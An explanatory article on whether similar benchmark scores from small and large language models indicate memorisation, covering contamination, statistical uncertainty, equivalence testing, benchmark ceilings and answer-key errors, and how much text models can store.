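# Whether similar accuracy of small and large language models on a benchmark indicates memorisation

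## The argument from equal scores to memorisation

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by making the same kind of prediction. Researchers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Small models have a few billion parameters, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more than a trillion. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right.

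Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that a high benchmark score is meaningful only if there is reason to think it predicts performance on similar tasks outside the test. Capability here means accuracy that carries over to new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A high score on a public benchmark may not show capability, because the questions circulate on the internet, where developers also collect training text. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Memorisation is storing particular training texts or answers, so that a model does better on them than on equivalent questions it has not seen. Recall is answering a question by retrieving a stored answer.

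*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation more narrowly, as reproducing a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) almost exactly, an ability that usually survives only small changes of wording. It uses "comprehension" for correct answers that rest on learned associations between words and hold up under rephrasing. The wider sense of memorisation is more useful for judging benchmark scores, since a model that has stored a leaked answer and can still retrieve it when the question is reworded has an advantage it would not have on a new question.

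When a small model scores almost as well as a large one, some readers conclude that both have memorised the test.

### The steps of the argument

A case from June 2026 shows why people might infer memorisation from similar scores. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported that their model of 3 billion parameters scored 94.3 on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, level with DeepSeek V3.2, a model more than 200 times as large, with 671 billion. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, the smaller model scored 76.4 and the larger one 78.3. Soon afterwards, gmays (2026) posted a link to *Why Weibo's tiny VibeThinker-3B has the AI world arguing over benchmarks again* on the forum Hacker News, where a commenter quoted the examination score and wrote, "Overfitting, no need to argue about anything I think?" Another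 granted that this was "the obvious answer" before raising a question about it. Overfitting is a broader charge than memorisation. It means that a model does better on a test than its mastery of the underlying skill would justify, for whatever reason.

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability grows with size, so a large model that works out its answers should beat a small one.
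2. Recall of leaked answers does not grow with size, so a small model can store them as well as a large one can.
3. The small model and the large model have equal, or nearly equal, scores.
4. So the scores reflect recall.

The first premise is generally true. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, report that small models now reach the scores that large models reached a few years ago, while today's large models still generally outperform today's small ones. The same pattern limits the premise, because a recent small model can match an older large one through better training alone. The third premise concerns measurement, including whether the benchmark leaves a stronger model room to score higher.

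The second premise is the one that needs evidence, since storing text takes capacity, which parameters provide. In the arithmetic experiments of *Too Big to Think* (2025), small models lacked the room to store their training data verbatim and learned rules that extended to new cases, while larger models stored pairs of inputs and outputs. If the same is true of benchmark questions, a leak should help the larger model more. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) instead assumes that larger models generalise better and therefore rely less on memorisation. The two claims are compatible, because a large model may be able to store more answers and also need them less. The effect on the gap in scores depends on which matters more for the benchmark. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models gained more from contaminated examples in about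 half of its model-benchmark pairings, and smaller ones gained more in some others.

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion needs a great deal of recall. Suppose that both models recall the same share *r* of the questions and work out the rest, and that the recalled questions are no easier or harder than the others. If their accuracies on unseen questions are *L* for the large model and *S* for the small one, their scores are *r* + (1 − *r*)*L* and *r* + (1 − *r*)*S*, and the gap between them is:

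(1 − *r*) × (*L* − *S*)

Consider two hypothetical models that would score 80% and 60% without memorised answers. If both recall the answers to half the benchmark, they score 90% and 80%, which is still a 10-point gap. They must recall 90% of the answers for the gap to shrink to two points, with scores of 98% and 96%. Shared recall should therefore produce near-equal scores close to the top of the scale. Lower down, it can do so only if both models would score poorly without the memorised answers, or if their scores would already be close.

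If only the small model has seen the questions, however, recalling half the benchmark is enough to raise its score from 60% to the large model's 80% in the same invented example. In *Catch me if you can!*, the best-known demonstration that leaked questions can produce equal scores, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 13 billion parameters on paraphrases and translations of test questions. It reached the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on three benchmarks, and scored 85.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects. A standard check for overlapping strings of words found no contamination. The experiment shows that a leak can close the gap between models and that a common safeguard can miss the leak. It does not support the stronger conclusion that both models memorised the test, because GPT-4 did not receive the special training.

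### How much equal scores should change a reader's mind

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. It is not enough that memorisation could produce equal scores. The number that matters is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of near-equal scores with memorisation to their probability without it. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

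odds of memorisation after seeing the scores = odds before × P(equal scores | memorisation) ÷ P(equal scores | no memorisation)

Here is an invented example. Before seeing any scores, a reader puts the probability of memorisation at 0.2. The reader judges that near-equal scores would turn up with probability 0.5 if the models had memorised the questions and 0.4 if they had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, and the new probability is:

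(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.10 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.24

The reader's probability has risen from 20% to 24%. Raising it from 20% to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 4.

Both probabilities in the ratio are averages, and most of the disagreement over cases like VibeThinker-3B is about what is being averaged. The probability of near-equal scores given memorisation is an average over leaks of every strength. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this probability is 0.9 after a heavy leak, in which the training data repeated the questions many times, and 0.2 after a light one. If three leaks in seven are heavy, the average is 0.5, as in the example. If only one in seven is heavy, the average drops to 0.3 and the likelihood ratio to 0.75, so equal scores lower the probability of memorisation from 0.20 to about 0.16. A reader therefore needs to know how heavy leaks typically are to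 tell whether equal scores make memorisation more or less likely.

The probability of a tie without memorisation covers every other way in which two models can tie. A reader who has checked those explanations and found them unlikely might lower it from 0.4 to 0.1. If the probability of a tie with memorisation stays at 0.5, the posterior probability of memorisation rises to about 0.56. The scores are unchanged, so the increase comes from excluding other explanations, which someone who infers overfitting directly from a tie has not done.

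### Opposite readings of the same pattern

The inference appears in published work in both directions. Pan (2026) gives the popular version in the blog post *Benchmark Contamination*, and writes that contamination is "artificially narrowing the gap between smaller and larger models". The figures next to that sentence are drops in accuracy of up to 22.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 19.0% on the harder MATH benchmark when the test questions are rephrased. Neither figure separates small models from large ones, so they are evidence that scores depend on familiar wording, but not evidence about the gap.

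*Performance Law of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar but more cautious argument. It offers a formula for predicting a model's score, and treats a result far above the prediction, such as 80 where the formula gives 60, as a sign of possible contamination and a reason to examine the training data. This is sensible, but it depends on the formula's accuracy, since a new training method that makes models better for their size could also produce scores far above the prediction.

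A second benchmark provides better evidence. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) examined a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters that ranked above the larger Command R+ on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short, isolated coding problems. The small model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, where it did significantly worse than Command R+. The paper interprets this as potential overfitting. That suspicion is based on the drop between benchmarks, and the high rank alone would not have justified it. But the benchmarks differ in difficulty and style, so the drop does not show that the model had stored HumanEval+ answers.

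Other researchers have treated strong results from small models as a sign against memorisation. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles and asked 20 models to fill the gaps. A model with 2 billion parameters received the highest quality rating, 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for one with 70 billion. The researchers argued that the variation in performance, including such reversals, is "more consistent with genuine capability differences than with uniform memorization effects".

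Reversals count against uniform memorisation, the idea that every model has absorbed the same texts to the same degree, but uneven memorisation could easily produce them if some developers' training data included the texts and others' did not. The scores are also ratings by another language model rather than accuracies, and when Hossain and colleagues tried a second judge, the ranking reversed for one of the two pairs of models they compared. Their direct evidence is stronger, since fewer than 0.15% of about 1.28 million responses came close to reproducing the missing text. They add that testing whether a given text was in the training data would offer firmer guarantees.

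*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes reversals to real differences in capability, after three tests for contamination. One test was based on the assumption that memorisation would produce stereotyped wording, and found that between 89% and 100% of responses were unique. This is evidence against the copying of whole solutions, but weaker evidence against the memorisation of final answers, since a model can give the same memorised answer in different words each time.

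An older example concerns a similar drop in accuracy rather than a similar score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, removed possibly contaminated questions from its benchmarks and scored the model again. On one benchmark, accuracy fell by a similar amount in GPT-3 and in a model 25 times smaller. The authors suspected that the removed questions were simply easier, because the smaller model had "much less capacity to memorize". This reasoning assumes the reverse of the popular argument's second premise, which treats similar behaviour at both sizes as a sign of shared recall.

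A wide gap between small and large models can also be attributed to memorisation. *RepLiQA* (2024) tested models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, without giving them any text to consult. Larger models consistently did better, and the paper attributes part of their lead to memorisation. Size helped less reliably on reading passages written for the study. This is a reasonable account of factual knowledge, though knowing many facts is different from having seen the test. It still needs further detail to be consistent with the popular argument that similar scores indicate memorisation. If a narrow gap makes memorisation more probable, a wide gap on the same benchmark must make the same kind of leak less probable. The gap cannot be evidence of memorisation if both results count as signs of it.

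### Why recall and capability can both be present

A single score can also reflect both recall and capability, which the argument treats as alternatives. A model may recall some answers and work out others, or recall an answer that it could have worked out anyway. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match GSM8K and measured how much worse each model did on them. They then compared that shortfall with the probability each model assigned to the text of the original test, a rough indicator of whether the model had seen it. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have a larger shortfall, which suggests partial memorisation. But some models assigned it a high probability and did almost as well on the new problems, and models that did overfit could still solve new problems.

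A gain in benchmark score can also fall between memorisation and general capability. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) distinguishes between two gains on a benchmark question, one from training on a reworded copy of that question and one from training on other questions in the same benchmark. In the second case the model has no stored answer to retrieve, but if the improvement does not extend to related benchmarks, the paper counts it as shallow generalisation, which falls well short of the capability most readers take a score to measure.

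Small and large models can score equally for reasons other than memorisation, most of them ordinary. The benchmark may have too few questions to reveal a real difference, or be so easy that both models score near the maximum. Both developers may have trained on material similar to the test, but not on the test itself. The small model may have learned from a larger model's outputs, or had better training after its initial stage, which Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* treats as the interesting part of that model. The task may need a skill that fits in few parameters. Xu and colleagues propose that mathematical reasoning is such a skill, unlike broad factual knowledge, and concede that their model still trails larger ones on knowledge-heavy questions. Or the large model may be losing marks for reasons unrelated to ability, for instance because it reasons for so long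 that it ends up with a wrong answer.

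## Checking that the scores are equal and the benchmark can tell models apart

The argument from equal scores works only if the scores really are equal, which readers often assume without checking. A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, so two models of different ability can get the same score by luck. They can also get the same score because the questions are too easy, too hard or too badly marked to separate them. These possibilities are quick to check, so it makes sense to rule them out before looking for leaked questions.

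### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have written. What readers want to know is a model's accuracy on the whole pool. The score on the sample will usually miss that figure by a little, and the standard error measures the typical size of the miss. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, then:

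standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If someone drew many samples of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

For a model that scores 80% on 30 questions, the standard error is 7.3 points and the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 14 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 66% and 94%. For a model that scores 90% on 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set, the interval is plus or minus 1.6 points.

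VibeThinker-3B matched DeepSeek V3.2 on a mathematics exam that has 30 problems a year. VibeThinker-3B's score of 94.3% does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, so it must be an average over several attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in any single attempt, but the score still depends on which problems the examiners set that year.

The formula also gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With 30 questions, a model that gets 29 right has an interval that runs from 90% to an impossible 103%, and a model that gets all 30 right has an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval,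 which works well on small samples, or a Bayesian interval. For a model that scores 80% on 30 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

Questions that come in groups add further uncertainty. Some reading benchmarks ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. On DROP, one such benchmark, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing from the same year, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. Published intervals can therefore be too narrow, and two models that appear tied may differ by more than the intervals suggest.

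### Comparing the models question by question

When both models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question gives more information than comparing their total scores. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so part of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. The remaining luck comes from the questions that only one model gets right.

Take an invented benchmark of 500 questions. Both models solve 380 of them, neither solves 75, only the small model solves 20, and only the large model solves 25. The scores are 80% and 81%, a gap of 1 point. If *b* is the number that only the small model solves and *c* the number that only the large model solves, then:

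standard error of the gap = √([(*b* + *c*) ÷ *n* − ((*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*)²] ÷ *n*)

The standard error is 1.34 points, so the 95% interval for the gap is about −1.6 to 3.6. A reader with only the two totals would have to treat them as independent, and would get an interval of −3.9 to 5.9.

Readers of most published comparisons can calculate only that wider interval. On the 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek V3.2. If each score came from a single attempt, the interval for the large model's lead would run from about −4 to 8 points, so the true difference could be one that many people would call substantial.

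McNemar's test also uses these disagreements. If the two models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that is right on any of the 45 disputed questions. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 would occur about 55% of the time, so the example gives no reason to think that either model is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact version of this test to check whether a modified model has lost accuracy.

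A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this source of error from the choice of questions and found that it was typically the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single attempts can detect the difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes paired intervals from the output of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, so paired analysis takes little extra work if someone has kept the answers to individual questions.

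Two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it, stored with less precise numbers to save memory. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of those they got different questions right. This can happen even between versions of one model, so an identical score is poor evidence that two separate models have memorised the same answers.

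### No significant difference is not equality

In the invented example the interval includes zero, and many papers would report "no significant difference". This means only that the data do not establish a gap, not that the gap is absent or small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call confusing the two one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. The confusion matters here because the fewer questions a small and a large model are tested on, the more likely the comparison is to miss a real difference between them.

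A claim that two models score equally needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would still count as negligible. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in favour of either model. With the usual 5% threshold, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

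In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points, so the two models can be called equivalent within a margin of 4 points but not within 3. Both results are consistent with finding no significant difference.

Two scores can also count as equivalent even when a test detects a difference between them. *NOLLI* (2026) compared the accuracy of 12 models on English and Korean puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 passed the equivalence test, although a paired test detected a difference between the languages for four of them. Those differences were no larger than 4.8 points.

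Singh gives the number of questions an equivalence test needs. If *d* is the share of questions on which the models disagree and *m* is the margin, both as fractions, then a test with an 80% chance of confirming a true tie needs about:

*n* = 6.18 × *d* ÷ *m*²

The invented models disagree on 9% of the questions, so confirming a tie within 2 points would take about 1,390 questions, and within 1 point four times as many. These are minimums, because they assume that the true gap is zero. Singh calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions on MMLU at the disagreement rates typical of compressed models. A small model and a large one probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would take more questions.

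Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

Tomek and colleagues advise setting the margin at the smallest difference that would matter for the question at hand. The natural comparison for judging whether a tie is suspicious is the gap between the two models on comparable benchmarks whose questions could not have leaked. A gap shown to be below 4 points needs explaining if the large model usually leads by 20, but not if it usually leads by 5.

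### Choosing a fair pair

Capability grows with size only if other things are roughly equal. The cleanest comparison is between small and large models that the same developer released together and trained in the same way. A comparison is unfair if one model has had only its initial training on text and the other has also been trained to follow instructions or to reason. VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 come from different developers who used different methods, so the tie between them could reflect many things besides size.

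Model size can be ambiguous because many large models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. DeepSeek V3.2 is more than 200 times as large as VibeThinker-3B by total parameters, but only about 12 times as large if we count just the 37 billion or so that are active at a time. An argument about memorisation should start from the total, which is the better guide to how much text a model could store. An argument about reasoning should give both numbers, because the active count is closer to how much computation the model does for each token.

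Some developers do not disclose their models' sizes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 50 billion parameters, with a footnote marking this as an estimate. It lists Kimi K2 by its 32 billion active parameters, although the model has about a trillion in total, and lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by its total. A ranking by size that mixes these measures can put models in the wrong order.

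The two models also need the same prompts, tool access, number of attempts and scoring rules. Small differences in these can change a score by more than model size plausibly could. Singh took a fixed set of one model's answers to GSM8K questions and changed only the rule for finding the final answer in the text. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Scores in two developers' announcements may therefore be equal only because the developers marked the answers differently.

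### Marks that large models lose by writing too much

Identical conditions can still favour one model, because models differ in how much they write. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. On 115 of the questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. The paper attributes this to the large models writing at excessive length and introducing errors as they did so.

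To test this, its author, Hakim, gave seven models the 115 questions again and told them to answer briefly, for example in under 50 words for a mathematics problem. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. The small models' lead therefore shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the arithmetic and science questions, the large models moved ahead by 7.7 and 15.9 points respectively. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the instruction to be brief made no useful difference. Hakim calls the overall two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because the large models in this experiment were more prone to the problem than large models in general.

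Asking for short answers raised the large models' scores in the experiment, but it is less clear why. The software stopped every answer at 512 tokens and marked an answer wrong if it could not find a final choice in the text. Short answers are easier to mark, so some of the gain may have come from scoring rather than better reasoning. The cut-off is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since half of the large models' answers were under 200 tokens. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% correctly, but a random sample contains few of the long answers that matter here.

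The paper also divides models by size inconsistently. It counts eleven models with at least 70 billion parameters, but its list contains four such models. Two of the four "large" models in the experiment have 32 billion and 67 billion parameters.

Even taken at face value, a deficit of 28.4 points on 7.7% of the questions lowers the large models' overall score by only about 2.2 points relative to the small models'. That is enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie, but not to hide a lead of 20 points. A reader with access to the models' responses can check for the problem by counting how many from each model hit the length limit or contained no answer that the software could read. Running both models again with a higher limit, and then with a request for brevity, will show whether the tie depends on the limit or on the length of the responses.

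### Questions that are too easy or too hard

A gap can be small because the questions give the stronger model no chance to show its strength. Designers of school and university examinations describe this with item response theory, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models. In their version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

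*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose that a small model has an ability of 3, a large one has an ability of 4, and *a* is 1 for every question. Their expected scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the test:

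| Difficulty of the questions | Small model (ability 3) | Large model (ability 4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 7 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, and neither model has memorised anything. Both models approach the ceiling (the highest score the benchmark allows in practice) on the easy questions and are near the floor on the hardest.

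Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then used these estimates to choose the most informative questions for each new model. A question is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability. For the small model in the table, a question of difficulty 0 provides less than a fifth as much information as one of difficulty 3. On MMLU, this method ranked models more reliably than random selection, with one-fiftieth as many questions.

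Many questions do little to tell models apart. In Hakim's collection, 17.3% of the questions were solved by at least 90% of the models, and another 9.8% were failed by more than 90%. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes a statistical analysis from the same year which found that many widely used benchmarks can no longer distinguish the leading models.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, became too easy to show large differences between the best models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models had passed 90% on it, and replaces each task with a harder one that calls for similar skills. On the new tasks, the best general-purpose model of early 2025 averaged 9.8% and the best model trained for reasoning averaged 44.8%. These are harmonic averages, which a few very low task scores can pull down sharply.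 The two models were not a small and a large version of the same model, so the gap does not measure the effect of size. But a test on which both scored above 90% could not show a gap that large.

The older tasks also had shortcuts. In one, a model had to name a shape from a series of drawing commands, and the answer was always "triangle" when the series contained three commands of a certain type. A small model and a large one could both learn that rule from examples and get equal scores without using geometry or memorised answers.

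Multiple-choice questions narrow the gaps between models' scores, because models can guess correctly when they don't know the answer. If a guess is correct with probability *g*, an expected score of *P* without guessing becomes *g* + (1 − *g*)*P*, so every gap is multiplied by 1 − *g*. The 23-point gap in the table falls to about 17 points with four options and to about 12 with two. Eight of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had only two possible answers.

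If two models both score 27% on a four-option test, where random guessing averages 25%, their scores match because neither can do the test. This is evidence against widespread recall, since models that could recall many of the answers would score well above chance.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty scoring

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100% because some of its official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, after annotators checked a subset by hand and looked up the questions' original sources where they could. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a finding that wrong official answers limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a similar test in Arabic, to about 96%. It also describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions, most often because the official answer was wrong. The share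 removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks.

A modest share of wrong answer keys will not produce a tie between models whose accuracies are far apart. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 95% and 85%, 6.49% of the keys are wrong, and a model that makes a mistake picks among the three wrong options at random. The models would score about 89% and 80%, still 9 points apart. Wrong keys matter much more when both models are close to 100% accuracy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* points out that when leading systems are within a point of one another, the few percent of labels that are wrong start to determine their order.

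In some benchmarks the faults are far more serious. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and traced 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grading software, and four to the models. Removing flawed questions and correcting the grading raised scores by 46 points on average. Such corrections can also widen the gap between two models. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, so the gap grew from 0.3 points to 3. Whether 3 points exceeds sampling error depends on how many questions remained, and neither developer has disclosed its model's size.

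Faulty marking software can have the same effect as a wrong answer key. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the LM Evaluation Harness while studying models they had trained on planted copies of the MATH test. When they submitted the benchmark's own reference solutions, the program marked only about 70% of them correct.

The fault arose because the Harness removed a formatting command from the official answers too early. MATH solutions put the final answer inside this command, which draws a box around it, and the marking program used the box to recognise the answer. Without the box, the program had no official answer to compare with for some questions, such as those with certain fractions as answers, and it gave every model zero on them whatever the model had written. The developers corrected the fault in version 0.4.8,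 released in August 2025, so MATH scores from this scoring method in earlier versions may be too low.

If the fault affected 30% of the questions regardless of difficulty, true scores of 90% and 80% would have appeared as 63% and 56%. The gap would have shrunk from 10 points to 7, and neither score would have looked close to the maximum. Two models that both score 65% would be near the highest possible score of 70%, but a reader may assume that they have plenty of room to improve. Marking the reference solutions takes a few minutes and exposes this kind of fault.

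### Measuring the gap again

The practical check is to correct the answer key, discard the questions that all models or no models solve, and mesure the accuracy gap between small and large models again on the rest. The correction should come first because a question that no model solves may have the wrong answer in the key.

Item response theory can help experts find likely errors in benchmarks too large to review in full. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right has poor discrimination, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had wrong labels. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to build a detector. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others.

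Reviewers should also check a random sample of the questions where the models' answers match the key. An audit that starts from the failures of strong models will mostly find corrections that raise those models' scores, and *Jais 3* acknowledges that its method misses faults in questions where every selected model agrees with the key. Those faults are the most revealing about memorisation, because a model that works out its answers has little reason to agree with a wrong key unless it shares a common misconception. A model that has memorised the key will keep giving the old answer after the key is corrected. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* therefore predicts that, if models had been repeating the public labels, correcting those labels should lower their accuracy on the questions whose labels changed.

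The researcher should next remove the questions that every model or no model solves. These should be identified from the results of other models, not the two being compared. In the invented benchmark of 500 questions, suppose that a panel of other models all solve 100 questions and all fail 35, and that the small and large models agree with the panel on these. The remaining 365 questions still contain the same 45 disagreements, so the gap rises from 1 point to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If the researcher instead removed every question on which the two models agreed, only the 45 disagreements would remain. The gap would rise to 11 points, with an interval from −18 to 40, but the researcher would have no new information about the models.

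As these figures show, discarding questions makes the gap a larger percentage without adding evidence. It is still useful because it expresses the gap as a share of the questions that could have revealed one, which makes it easier to compare with gaps on other benchmarks. To measure the gap more precisely, the researcher has to add questions of suitable difficulty. It is also better to keep the discarded questions for further testing. Some of the questions that every model solves may be easy, but others may have leaked most widely, and the researcher can find out which by testing the models on altered versions.

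If a clear gap opens after these corrections, the original tie came from the benchmark, and memorisation isn't needed to explain it. If the interval for the difference in accuracy still includes both zero and the gap we would expect from the models' sizes, we can't tell from this benchmark whether the models are tied. There is an equality to explain only if the whole interval falls within a margin chosen in advance. Whether memorisation would produce that equality depends on how much each model can store.

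## How much small and large models remember

Even very small models have more than enough capacity to store a benchmark, so the argument that equal scores indicate memorisation can't be dismissed on grounds of capacity. How much models store in practice, however, depends heavily on their size.

### Room for a benchmark

Storage is measured in bits, where one bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, so a string contained 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write out the strings using the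 trained model's predictions, and counted that saving as the amount the model had stored.

The amount stored rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2 bits, from models trained on invented facts. Either figure would give a model more than enough capacity to store a benchmark.

MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options each. Recording one choice out of four takes 2 bits, so the whole answer key needs about 28,000 bits, which would fit in roughly 8,000 parameters. The prompt contains the question, so the model only has to link it to the right letter.

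Storing full solutions takes more. The MATH test set, with its 5,000 problems and worked solutions, comes to about 1.4 million tokens. A model that memorises this text has to store only the part it could not have predicted anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that, without leaked copies, a model's average error on each token could not fall below 3.594, however much computing power went into training. That figure is in units based on natural logarithms, and dividing it by 0.693 gives 5.2 bits. The comparison is then:

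needed for the MATH test set: 1.4 million tokens × 5.2 bits ≈ 7 million bits

available in a model of 34 million parameters: 34 million × 3.6 bits ≈ 122 million bits

The test set would take up about 6% of the model. A model this small predicts text less well than the estimated limit, so it would have more to store, but even at 10 bits per token the share would be 11%. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of VibeThinker-3B, could hold nearly 1,500 copies of the test set.

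A model with enough capacity to store a benchmark may not memorise it, because the rest of the training data also takes up capacity. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their 34-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, or 680 million tokens. If that text also needed about 5.2 bits per token, it would contain almost 30 times as much information as the model could hold. When they included up to ten copies of the MATH test set in the training data, the model's scores stayed close to the baseline, although it had ample capacity for the test set.

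Morris and colleagues also got their capacity figure by training models on the same strings many times. A model trained on 8 million random strings saw each one about 250 times, and still stored little more than half as much as it did with smaller sets. They expected it to store more with further training.

On ordinary web text, models memorised passages until they reached their capacity, then began to learn patterns that also applied to new text. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, they completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen. A model of any size is therefore unlikely to be able to reproduce from memory a benchmark question that appeared once in a large training set.

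### How recall grows with size

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement of how recall varies with model size. It tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, by giving them the openings of passages from their training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorised passages by about 19 percentage points.

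The sample was chosen to include many passages that appear repeatedly in the training data, so the 19-point figure does not apply to typical text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%.

A large model might complete more passages because it is better at predicting text. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same openings to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size to the GPT-Neo models but were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Larger GPT-Neo models therefore completed more passages mostly because they had memorised more.

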